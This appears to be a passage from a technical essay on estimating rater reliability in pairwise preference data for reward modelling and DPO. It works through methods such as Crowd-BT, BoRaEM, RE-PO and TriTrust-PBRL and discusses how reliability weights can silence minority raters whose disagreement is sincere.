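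Jin and colleagues object that the flip model doesn't extend naturally to rankings of more than two items. This limitation matters for data like InstructGPT's, which began as rankings. In the scale model, a rater sorts the outputs by perceived score, which gives a probability for the whole ranking. The flip model needs an extra rule to specify how a rater gets a ranking partly wrong.

Some habits fit neither model well. A rater who always picks the left-hand output will get a q near ½ from Crowd-BT, as Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*. Ignoring such a rater is reasonable if the rater never reads the outputs, but wasteful if the rater defaults to the left-hand one only when tired. In their model, factorBT, each rater answers by the Bradley–Terry rule with some probability, and otherwise position or another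 irrelevant feature influences the answer.

### Fitting scores and reliabilities together

Crowd-BT alternates between improving the scores with the reliabilities held fixed and improving the reliabilities with the scores held fixed. The result can depend on the starting point, so Chen and colleagues recommend starting every rater at q = 1 and fitting the scores first. They consider this safe if the average rater does better than random. Otherwise, they suggest giving each rater a handful of comparisons with known answers and starting that rater's q at the share answered correctly.

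The fit can also fail if one group of outputs wins every comparison with another group. The likelihood then keeps rising as the gap between the two groups' scores grows, so no finite set of scores is best. Crowd-BT solves this by adding an imaginary output that wins once and loses once against each real output, according to a perfect rater. This pulls all the scores gently towards the imaginary output's score.

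Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the scale model with an algorithm called BoRaEM. It uses expectation–maximization, but the hidden quantities are not latent labels. The difficulty is that the logistic function makes the likelihood hard to maximize. BoRaEM adds an artificial random variable to each comparison, chosen so that the log-likelihood becomes quadratic in the coefficients and quadratic in the scores once the variable's value is known. The E-step replaces this variable with its average,

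κᵢ = tanh(zᵢ/2)/(2zᵢ)

where zᵢ is the rater's current coefficient times dᵢ, and dᵢ is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. When zᵢ is 0, κᵢ is ¼. The M-step then has simple solutions. For fixed scores, a rater's new coefficient is

α = Σᵢ dᵢ / (2 Σᵢ κᵢdᵢ²)

with both sums over the comparisons that the rater judged. For fixed coefficients, the best scores solve a set of linear equations. BoRaEM alternates between these two updates several times within each M-step.

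Suppose a rater has judged ten comparisons, each with a score gap of 2, and picked the higher-scored output in eight of them. Σdᵢ is 8 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 12, and Σdᵢ² is 40. From a starting coefficient of 0.8, κ is 0.2075, and the new coefficient is 12/(2 × 0.2075 × 40) = 0.723. If the scores stay fixed, the next two rounds give 0.701 and 0.695, and the coefficient settles at 0.693, where σ(2α) is 0.8. BoRaEM also uses a prior that pulls coefficients towards zero. Here it would lower the first estimate from 0.723 to 0.645. It has less effect on raters who have judged more comparisons.

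The formula also shows why mistakes on easy comparisons count so heavily in the scale model. Picking the wrong output instead of the right one lowers Σdᵢ by 8 when the gap is 4, but only by 1 when the gap is 0.5.

### What the convergence result covers

Like EM for Dawid–Skene, BoRaEM never lowers the likelihood but can miss the best overall fit. Shejole and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement. They also prove a stronger result about each M-step, which fits two lists of numbers, the coefficients and the scores, so that their products match a table of target values as closely as possible. Such problems can have poor local solutions, but they show that under certain conditions every local solution is close to the best one. The margin depends on how well any two lists could reproduce the table.

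The theorem is better evidence that the method is sensible than that it will work on a given dataset, because its conditions are very restrictive. All scores must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the largest possible gap is 0.2, and even a rater with a coefficient of 1 would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. In practice, BoRaEM rescales the scores to a root-mean-square of 1, well outside this range. The number of comparisons must also grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items. For the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but the dataset has only 250,249 comparisons. Finally, no rater's comparisons may form a cycle, which rules out a rater who compares A with B, B with C, and A with C.

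### Tests on real and simulated raters

In the larger dataset, FaceAge, raters judge which of two people in photographs is older, and the answer key is the photographed people's actual ages. In the smaller one, raters judge which of two passages is harder to read. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters equal | 79.01 | 68.04 |
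| Crowd-BT (flip model) | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| Jin and colleagues' method (scale model) | 79.20 | 69.53 |
| BoRaEM (scale model) | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Modelling the raters adds about 0.2 points on FaceAge and between 1.5 and 2 points on reading difficulty. The small gain on FaceAge isn't surprising, because its creators had already removed raters who failed on pairs with large age differences. The flip model does slightly better on one dataset and the scale model on the other, so neither is clearly better in these tests. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed, as it took about 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 for Jin and colleagues' method and 138 for Crowd-BT.

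The differences were larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad raters to FaceAge. One test added raters who answered at random, another added raters who always favoured one side of the screen, and a third added raters who deliberately gave the wrong answer. A fourth test combined all three types equally. The artificial raters judged as many comparisons on average as the real ones and made up as much as 44.4% of all raters. BoRaEM and Jin and colleagues' method held up best, followed by Crowd-BT and factorBT, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model lost a lot of accuracy. The real raters were always in the majority, so these tests don't cover a crowd in which most people give wrong answers.

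Extra parameters can also make estimates worse when comparisons are scarce. Shejole and colleagues found that ordinary Bradley–Terry beat the methods that model rater quality under these conditions, in simulations without adversaries. Jin and colleagues found something similar with nine simulated raters and 20 items, using the rank correlation between the estimated and true orders (1 is a perfect match). When three raters were far better than the other six and everyone answered most of the comparisons, the scale model scored 0.964 and Bradley–Terry 0.879. When all nine were equally good and each answered about a fifth of the comparisons, Bradley–Terry scored 0.820 and the scale model 0.807.

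In the first of those tests, Crowd-BT scored 0.962, almost the same as the scale model, even though the scale model generated the simulated votes. Choosing the right model of rater error may therefore matter much less than allowing raters to differ at all, at least when ranking a fixed set of items.

### Reliability inside language-model training

*RE-PO* brings the flip model into direct preference optimization and related methods. Instead of a separate score for each item, the scores come from the language model in training. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the observed choice under the Bradley–Terry rule, and let q be the rater's current reliability. The posterior probability that the label is correct is

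w = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

For DPO, taking log-odds gives a familiar form:

ln(w/(1 − w)) = d + ln(q/(1 − q))

where d is the score of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The second term is the rater's log-odds weight, exactly as in the one-coin model. The score gap takes the place that a learned classifier has in Raykar and colleagues' method, and there is only one rater's vote in the sum. A rater with reliability 0.9 has a weight of 2.197, so w falls below ½ once the model favours the rejected output by more than that.

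RE-PO then trains on both possible labels, in proportion to their posterior probabilities:

loss = −w ln p − (1 − w) ln(1 − p)

When w is low, the second term dominates. Each step still moves the score gap towards the observed choice if the rater's reliability is above ½, because the step is proportional to w − p and w is then always larger than p. This push can become very small, but it does not change direction for a label that is probably wrong, contrary to what *RE-PO* says. The table compares it with the push in ordinary DPO, which is 1 − p, for a rater with reliability 0.9.

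| Model's probability for the observed choice | Posterior that the label is correct | Push with RE-PO | Push with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.99 |

RE-PO gives almost no weight to labels that are very unlikely under the current model, whereas ordinary DPO gives those labels the most weight. Training moves the model against a rater's label only if the rater's estimated reliability drops below ½.

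As in the one-coin M-step, a rater's new q is the average of w over that rater's labels. In practice, RE-PO updates q after each small batch of comparisons, moving it a tenth of the way towards the batch's average. At the start of DPO, the model in training is identical to the starting model, so every score gap is zero, p is ½ and w equals q. The updates therefore leave q unchanged until the model has learned something.

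In one example of a low posterior, the prompt asked for a document's topic as a single number from 1 to 14. The chosen answer gave the right number but then added many invented documents and classifications, several of them wrong. The rejected answer gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at about 0.04, which seems reasonable.

### When RE-PO recovers the true reliability

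*RE-PO* proves that, with unlimited data, repeating the reliability update leads to each rater's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities already match the true preference probabilities and are not all ½. With the model held fixed, the log-likelihood is a strictly concave function of the reliability q, so it has a single peak, which is at the true reliability.

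The reliability estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the model is calibrated. Suppose a rater with reliability 0.9 judges comparisons whose true score gap is 2, and so picks the better output 80.5% of the time. If the model overstates the gap as 4, the update converges to a reliability of 0.82, because the model predicts more agreement than even a perfectly reliable rater would show. If the model understates the gap as 1, the estimate rises to 1. If the model has every preference backwards, the same calculation gives 0.1. *RE-PO* acknowledges that the method might fail if it started from a badly misaligned model.

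A controlled test with a small language model supports the theorem under favourable conditions. The test treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth and created raters of known reliability by randomly reversing some preferences in copies of a dataset. With two such raters, the reliability estimates stayed steady for the one with no added errors and fell as expected for the other. But the flip model assumes that errors are random reversals, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles raters whose mistakes depend on the outputs.

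### What RE-PO's results say about weighting raters

The main experiments used answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The training data had no rater identities, so RE-PO treated every label as coming from one virtual rater. The table shows percentage win rates on AlpacaEval 2, controlled for length. Label smoothing is a simpler remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain by the same amount. CPO is a variant of DPO that also directly raises the probability of the chosen answer.

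| Model | Method | Ordinary | With label smoothing | With RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 |
| Mistral-7B | IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 |
| Mistral-7B | CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | IPO | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | SimPO | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | CPO | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

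RE-PO improved all eight scores, by 3.4 points on average, and beat label smoothing in six cases. Since there was only one rater, the improvement must come from discounting labels that were unlikely under the model, not from telling good raters from bad ones. The scale model couldn't discount such labels with a single rater in DPO, because one shared coefficient would only change the setting β.

MultiPref, with its 227 identified raters, provides the only test of separate weights. Adding RE-PO to DPO raised Mistral's length-controlled score from 28.8 to 31.8, and Llama also improved, as mentioned earlier. With a different language model as the judge, the gains were similar, at 2.7 points for Mistral and 4.1 for Llama. These are solid improvements over ordinary DPO, but they are about the same size as the gains with one virtual rater, so it is unclear how much the individual weights contribute.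 Measuring their contribution would require training on MultiPref twice, once with 227 reliabilities and once with a single shared one.

The largest gain, 7 points for Mistral with DPO, also depends on the settings. It came from starting q at 0.9. Starting values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave scores of 30.9, 31.1 and 31.4, about 2 to 3 points above ordinary DPO. Changing the speed of the reliability updates moved the score between 30.1 and 35.5. According to the theorem, the starting value should matter little in the end, so either the reliabilities don't converge during a normal training run or a good part of the 7 points is chance.

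Most of the estimates for MultiPref's raters were close to 1, with a tail of much lower values. The main group moved closer to 1 as the starting value rose from 0.80 to 0.99, which suggests that the estimates had not fully converged. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization gave the same dataset's raters an average score of only 0.646. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, partly because that method also counts mistakes about ties. But a developer who wanted to drop every rater below 0.7 would get very different lists from the two methods.

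### The reward reversal ambiguity

In the scale model, the probability of each vote depends only on the product αΔ, so it stays the same if every score and every rater's coefficient change sign. A reward model that ranks the worst outputs highest can therefore fit the data as well as the right one, provided it also gives the good raters negative coefficients. The flip model has the same problem when every score changes sign and each q becomes 1 − q. This is the reversed solution from Dawid–Skene, but it is more dangerous here because training would then favor the outputs that good raters reject.

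Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study this ambiguity in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, jointly learns a reward model for simulated robots and a signed trust value for each rater, which is that rater's coefficient in the scale model. Updates raise a rater's trust when their votes agree with the current reward. If the votes consistently oppose it, trust falls below zero and the rater's preferences count in reverse. Random votes have no consistent effect, so trust tends to drift back to zero.

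The votes provably determine the rewards and trust values up to three changes that leave the fit unaffected. A developer can add a constant to every reward, multiply the rewards by a positive factor and divide the trust values by it, or reverse the sign of both. The result requires chains of comparisons that connect all the items, and shared comparisons that connect all the raters. TriTrust-PBRL removes the rescaling by setting the largest absolute trust value to 1. The added constant is harmless, but the sign remains undetermined.

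The starting point of training has to determine which way the reward points. TriTrust-PBRL starts with a reward of zero for everything and equal positive trust for every rater, so the first training step is close to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, in which the majority of raters determines the reward's direction. Raters who agree with that direction then gain trust and the others lose it, which reinforces the initial direction.

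Hosseini and colleagues tested this with four simulated raters, who each judged a separate set of comparisons. The true coefficient was 1 for reliable raters, 0 for random raters and −1 for adversaries. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs in which the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one.

| Raters | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
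| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100 | 18 |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100 | 36 |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0 | 62.5 |

With the zero start, the method always sided with the majority, even when it was wrong. When three of the four raters were adversaries, it treated them as reliable and reversed the votes of the one who was. With a reliable majority, the random start did much worse, succeeding only 18% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues explain that large random rewards point in an arbitrary direction, and that raters who happen to agree with it are treated as reliable first. That should lead to success about half the time, so it doesn't fully account for the lower rate. With smaller random values, similar to those in a newly created neural network, at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority were still correct.

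A larger test with ten raters covered all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial raters. Starting from zero, the method got the direction right in about 99% of runs where reliable raters outnumbered adversaries. Random raters made little difference unless the numbers of reliable and adversarial raters were nearly equal, so reliable raters don't need to be a majority of all raters.

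Other methods rely on the same assumption. Crowd-BT starts every rater at a reliability of 1, Jin and colleagues' method starts every coefficient at 1, BoRaEM starts at 0.8, and RE-PO usually starts at 0.9. In each case, the first fit follows the majority vote. Shejole and colleagues report that BoRaEM is equally accurate on FaceAge when every coefficient starts at a negative value of the same size. Such a start should reverse the whole ranking, so equal accuracy suggests that something outside the likelihood corrected the sign of the scores before evaluation. A developer without an answer key couldn't rely on that correction, but a few comparisons with known answers would be enough to detect a reversed reward.

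### Signed trust in robot training

Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. All the raters were simulated too, usually three reliable ones and one adversary. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that treats all raters equally stayed near zero, and one that filters out suspicious comparisons succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. When a random rater replaced the adversary, every method learned something and the differences were smaller.

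Consistent adversaries can be useful because their votes contain the same information as a reliable rater's once the method reverses them. In a walking task with two reliable raters and two random ones, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons when a fifth rater was an adversary and 263 when the fifth was random. The adversary's advantage over the random rater appeared in three of four such pairs of crowds and had nearly vanished by 3,000 comparisons. An adversary who reverses only some answers is less informative. In a separate test, the fourth rater acted as an adversary only part of the time, at random, and the trust value for that rater ended near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored the rater's votes.

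The walking task was also used to compare TriTrust-PBRL directly with the flip model. With two reliable raters, two random ones and an adversary, TriTrust-PBRL reached a score of about 950, while a flip-model version levelled off around 850 and later dropped to about 700. Both models can represent these raters exactly, because coefficients of 1, 0 and −1 give the same probabilities as reliabilities of 1, ½ and 0, so the difference in scores isn't evidence that the scale model describes errors better. It more likely comes from TriTrust-PBRL's training, which multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight that shrinks as the rater's trust coefficient approaches zero. Random raters therefore lose influence faster than they would under the scale model alone. Without this weight, TriTrust-PBRL's score levelled off at about 550, well below the flip-model version's.

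In the robot experiments, as in the four-rater tests, no two raters judged the same pair of movements, so the proof about what the votes determine doesn't apply. The raters' votes are linked only because they all train the same neural network. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that how much one rater's votes reveal about another's depends on the network and the data. Their success is encouraging for datasets with one vote per comparison, but it comes from a few simulated raters whose behaviour never changes between comparisons.

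All of these methods estimate a rater's reliability partly from the scores of the model being trained. A rater can therefore lose influence by disagreeing with that model, even when the model is wrong.

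## What do the estimates measure when raters sincerely disagree?

When raters want different things from the outputs, Dawid–Skene mostly measures how often each rater agrees with the dominant group. A careful rater with unusual preferences can then get the same low score as a careless rater with common ones.

### Seven raters and three

Suppose ten raters judge the same large set of comparisons. Seven share one set of preferences and three share another, and the two groups prefer different outputs on 40% of the comparisons. All ten raters are equally careful. Each reports their own preference 90% of the time and picks the other output by mistake 10% of the time.

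EM usually starts from the majority vote. The seven outvote the three on about 88% of the contested comparisons, and most of the others end in a 5-to-5 tie, so the first labels mostly follow the larger group. Its members then agree with the labels more often, gain weight and pull the labels closer still to their own preferences. Once the latent label has settled there, each majority rater has an estimated accuracy of 0.9. A minority rater matches the label by reporting correctly when the groups agree, or by slipping when they differ:

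0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The log-odds weight is ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 for a minority rater and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for a majority rater. The minority casts 30% of the votes but has about 6% of the total weight.

More generally, let d be the share of comparisons on which the groups differ, and let a be the chance that a rater reports their own preference. If p is a minority rater's estimated accuracy, then

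2p − 1 = (1 − 2d)(2a − 1)

The first factor measures how closely the minority's preferences match the majority's, and the second measures care. The estimate contains only their product. The table shows the result for a = 0.9, assuming that the latent label is always the majority's preference.

| Groups differ on | Minority rater's estimated accuracy | Log-odds weight | Minority's share of the weight |
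|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 30% |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 23% |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 | Votes count in reverse |

In the last row, three sincere votes for B make A more likely to win. When all ten raters prefer A, the minority's votes for A count as evidence for B. TriTrust-PBRL would give such raters negative trust, and RE-PO would train against their labels.

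Negative weights probably require a dataset that concentrates on divisive questions. The crowdworkers and experts whom Jha compared chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the comparisons where each group was unanimous, which is close to the table's second row. That figure is a lower bound on their disagreement, because unanimous comparisons tend to be easier. Crowdworkers and experts also aren't grouped by taste, so each group may contain sharper divisions.

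### A split vote becomes a near-certain label

Now take one contested comparison on which all ten raters vote for the output they prefer, seven for A and three for B. The posterior log-odds of A are

7 × 2.197 − 3 × 0.323 = 14.4

which means odds of about 1.8 million to 1. A headcount would record 70% support for A. The difference matters if a developer trains on these numbers as soft labels, because the loss is then smallest when the score gap between A and B equals the log-odds of the label. The table gives the label and the resulting gap for four ways of counting the same votes.

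| How the votes count | Label for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 70% | 0.85 |
| In proportion to estimated accuracy | 78% | 1.29 |
| In proportion to log-odds weight | 94% | 2.77 |
| Dawid–Skene posterior | 99.9999% | 14.4 |

Unequal weights explain only part of the certainty. If all ten raters had an estimated accuracy of 0.9, a seven-to-three vote would still give posterior odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, because the model assumes that one answer is right and that all ten raters are trying to report it.

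The posterior is reasonable if the question is only whether the group of seven prefers A, which is almost certain. But it doesn't describe how many people prefer A or how strongly they do. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, lists a soft version of Dawid–Skene among the methods that preserve uncertainty and "value pluralism" by keeping a distribution over labels. In this example, the distribution preserves almost nothing of the minority's view, because it represents uncertainty about which single answer is correct.

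### What equal weighting keeps

Equal weighting also favours the majority. When all ten raters vote on every comparison, the majority of seven wins nearly every contested one under either method. A score gap of 0.85 still ranks A above B, so training makes A more likely relative to B.

How much more often the trained model produces A than B depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equal probability. With β = 1 and a score gap of 0.85, the trained model produces A seven times for every three times it produces B, which matches the raters' preferences. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 4,800 times as often as B. Equal weighting therefore preserves the size of the raters' split in the scores, but the trained model's answers may not reflect it.

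The size of the gap also matters when one quality must be weighed against another. If the seven raters like long answers and the three like short ones, a modest advantage in accuracy can outweigh length when the gap is small, but a gap of 14.4 would make length nearly decisive.

Reward models don't always learn small reward gaps from split votes. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. It predicted an average reward gap of 1.57 between the two outputs when raters agreed, and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one output and others strongly preferred the other.

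The two methods differ more when fewer people judge each comparison. Suppose a developer randomly assigns three of the ten raters to each comparison, and everyone votes for the output they prefer. In 18% of the contested comparisons, at least two of the three raters belong to the minority, so the minority wins under a headcount. With the weights above, two minority raters have a combined weight of 0.65 and can't outvote one majority rater, so the minority wins only when all three raters belong to it, which happens less than 1% of the time.

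A minority rater also loses influence on questions where the groups want the same thing. Suppose the groups differ only about tone, and a comparison is decided by a factual error that all ten raters would object to. Two minority raters choose A and one majority rater chooses B. All three are right 90% of the time on such questions, so A is nine times as likely as B to be the better output. Dawid–Skene still favours B by almost 5 to 1, because its accuracy estimates mostly reflect disagreement about tone.

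### What the example simplifies

Real raters have preferences that overlap in some areas and diverge in others, rather than forming two groups with identical preferences inside each. They also differ in how carefully they report their preferences, and few of them judge the same comparisons. If everyone reported their own preference 80% of the time instead of 90%, the minority would still have only about 7% of the weight, up from 6%.

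The assumption that the two groups are equally consistent matters more. A smaller group can sometimes determine the latent label if it is more consistent, as four raters could outweigh eleven in the earlier Spectral Meta-Learner example. The majority would then lose influence because it disagreed with the minority.

Shared views also break the assumption that errors are independent. Once the latent label follows the majority, the minority's "errors" occur together on the contested comparisons. All three minority raters vote against the latent label 29% of the time, whereas three independent raters with accuracy 0.58 would do so only 7% of the time. A model that allows more than one true label per comparison could use this pattern, but Dawid–Skene cannot represent it.

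Correcting for the dependence while keeping a single latent label would reduce the minority's influence. When its three members agree, Dawid–Skene gives their votes a combined log-odds weight of 0.97. A calculation that accounts for their shared preferences gives 0.40, because the second and third votes add little information about what the majority prefers.

Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest treating a bloc of people with correlated judgements as one voter, weighted by the bloc's own accuracy. Which raters form a bloc depends on the question. If the question is what the majority prefers, the seven raters provide seven separate reports. If it is which output is better by some outside standard, and the seven agree only because they share a taste, their judgements are closer to one report than seven. *JABER* (2026),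 a method for checking labels made by people and AI systems, allows for agreement either because the label is right or because the judges share a bias, whereas Dawid–Skene allows for only the first explanation.

### Finding a fact or combining interests

The strongest argument for weighting by accuracy comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above ½, of choosing it. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

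Log-odds weights extend this argument to voters who differ in accuracy. In Shapley and Grofman's example of five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, a weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority and 90% for either of the two most accurate people alone. Those two decide the vote when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Giving the other three less influence isn't unfair to anyone, because all five want the group to find the correct answer.

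The argument assumes that a correct answer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls this reliance on facts about correctness the theorems' central philosophical commitment. The facts can be moral as well as empirical, but they must not depend on how the group votes. Judgements of taste may not meet this condition. The entry also warns about ambiguous questions, as when voters in a presidential election might be asked either who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Which answer is better?" can be ambiguous in the same way.

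Raters who agree completely about the facts may still disagree about which output is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one option and is shorter. If A's two qualities have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Until someone decides how to weigh completeness against brevity, there is no latent label that would make either choice an error.

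A possible reply comes from Shapley and Grofman, who say that where no choice is correct in itself, one can define the correct choice as the one an infinitely large population would make by majority vote. Under this definition, the minority raters' accuracy of 0.58 is a meaningful estimate of how well their votes predict majority opinion, and low weights are appropriate for predicting it. But a good prediction of what most people want doesn't justify ignoring everyone else. The definition also treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 99%.

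The theorem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* doesn't apply to combining interests, because the seven and the three are not pooling evidence about a shared goal. A developer might count everyone equally, protect a minority on questions that affect it most, or train separate models. Each choice needs a moral or practical argument, and a rater's rate of agreement with the others isn't one.

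*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) connects the choice of method to what the developer wants raters to do. Raters may extend the developer's judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with them. If the seven and the three worked under those instructions, one group could be wrong. However, Dawid–Skene would score both groups by their agreement with other raters. If the seven had misread the instructions, their misreading would become the latent label. Checking the raters against comparisons labelled by the researchers would be a better test.

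For raters who provide evidence, Coyne distinguishes facts from a community's preferences. A single winning answer can be appropriate for a fact, and Condorcet's reasoning may support it. When the question is what a community prefers, the distribution of opinion is the fact to estimate, so Coyne recommends keeping the percentages, which here means recording the 7-to-3 vote as 70%.

Raters who are given authority to decide resemble a small legislature, and their claim to that authority rests on being a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne argues that agreement between raters is the wrong test of quality both for this role and for measuring community preferences, because neither purpose requires people to agree. The same objection applies to Dawid–Skene reliability, because it is estimated from patterns of agreement.

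Many datasets mix these purposes. Coyne notes that InstructGPT's instructions asked for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose standard of harm to apply. Some raters may follow company policy, others their own views, and others their guess about community standards. Coyne recommends separating the dimensions and handling each appropriately. A developer could ask whether an answer contains a false claim and weight those votes by the raters' estimated accuracy, then separately ask which length people prefer and keep the percentage who chose each. That seems a better use of Dawid–Skene than applying it to one overall choice.

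### How much of the disagreement is error?

Defenders of reliability weights can fairly object that the seven-and-three example leaves out the problem they are trying to solve, since many comparisons do have a better answer and some raters are careless. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 judgements of chatbot answers and discarded 151, about one in six, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Even Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that much preference data reflects real preferences, accept that people probably have stable views when one output is clearly better.

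The case for weighting real preference data by estimated rater reliability depends on how much of the disagreement is error. Zhang and colleagues find that individual taste or an unclear request influences more than 75% of disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Besides length, the most common causes include formatting (20% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2) and prompts with several valid interpretations (20% and 22%). For example, someone who asks a chatbot to "pretend you are a postgresql server" might want a description of the database or an imitation of its command line. Differences over how a model should refuse a request contributed to 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref.

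These figures probably understate random error. The researchers looked for features of the outputs that could explain each disagreement, and two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or format. Because the outputs don't show whether a rater clicked the wrong button, the researchers could easily attribute such a slip to taste.

Jha's results on MultiPref suggest that similarity in quality between outputs isn't the main reason raters disagree. If it were, raters should disagree less as the difference in quality grows. Jha divided the comparisons into three groups by the quality gap between the models that wrote the outputs. The crowdworkers' and experts' majority labels differed on 48.1% of the comparisons in the group with the smallest gap and 51.4% in the group with the largest. However, a large average gap between two models doesn't guarantee a clear difference in every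 pair of outputs.

MultiPref's raters also seem internally consistent. They made an overall choice between outputs and scored them on separate criteria. Pan and colleagues used a rule that picks an output only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice only 0.6% of the time when applied to that rater's own scores, but 28.8% of the time when applied to the average of the other raters' scores on the same 2,707 comparisons. Using just one other rater's scores produced a similar increase, so averaging wasn't the cause.

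That is good evidence that raters don't choose at random after scoring the outputs, but it doesn't show that their scores are right. A rater who misses a false claim will score the output too high for accuracy and then choose it, so the choice will be consistent with the mistaken score. Raters may also first decide which output they like and then adjust the scores to fit.

Asking raters the same question again after a delay is a better test of random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later, with their earlier answers hidden. They were giving personal preferences between answers to their own queries, so no one else's standard applied. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

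If people have stable preferences and report them correctly with probability a each time, two reports match with probability a² + (1 − a)². A match rate of 68% corresponds to a = 0.8. This estimate of a may be slightly too low, because people could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. At a = 0.8, two people with identical preferences would contradict each other almost a third of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a substantial part of the disagreement between raters doesn't come from different values.

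*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports high rates of inconsistency even among screened, qualified evaluators who compared complex, high-quality answers. Some of their sets of choices could not have come from any single ranking.

Some of this instability may have causes other than carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 57% as cases with no real preference to report, such as ratings of a routine greeting. In another 32%, people seemed to form a preference on the spot, and a different consideration may have come to mind each time. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later rated the same answer at 54. A reader could reasonably see the answer as balanced or as evasive. These percentages describe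 only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common such responses are overall.

Studies of other subjective tasks also find a mixture of valid disagreement and error. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) judged 76% of disagreements in a dataset of sexist posts to be valid, mostly because more than one label was defensible. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that differences in preference data express the diversity of human values, but acknowledges that these differences are still hard to separate from errors in practice.

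Taste and unclear requests seem to cause much of the disagreement, and raters are also less consistent than the 90% in the worked example. Dawid–Skene will correct some real mistakes in such data, but its reliability scores alone don't show whether a low-scoring rater is careless or merely unusual.

### Whose judgements lose influence

In some tasks, raters who disagree with the majority know something the majority doesn't. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites research by Patton and colleagues on labelling aggression in gang-related tweets. People from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such people are rare on general crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote would usually overrule them. The paper places Dawid–Skene among the methods that seek one correct label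 and account for raters' errors. Unlike a majority vote, reliability weights would also reduce the experienced raters' influence on every other tweet they judged.

This is a problem even for a developer who cares only about facts. Whether a message is a threat may have a correct answer, and the few raters who understand its slang may be the most accurate. If the other raters all misread the slang in the same way, Dawid–Skene would count their shared error as accuracy.

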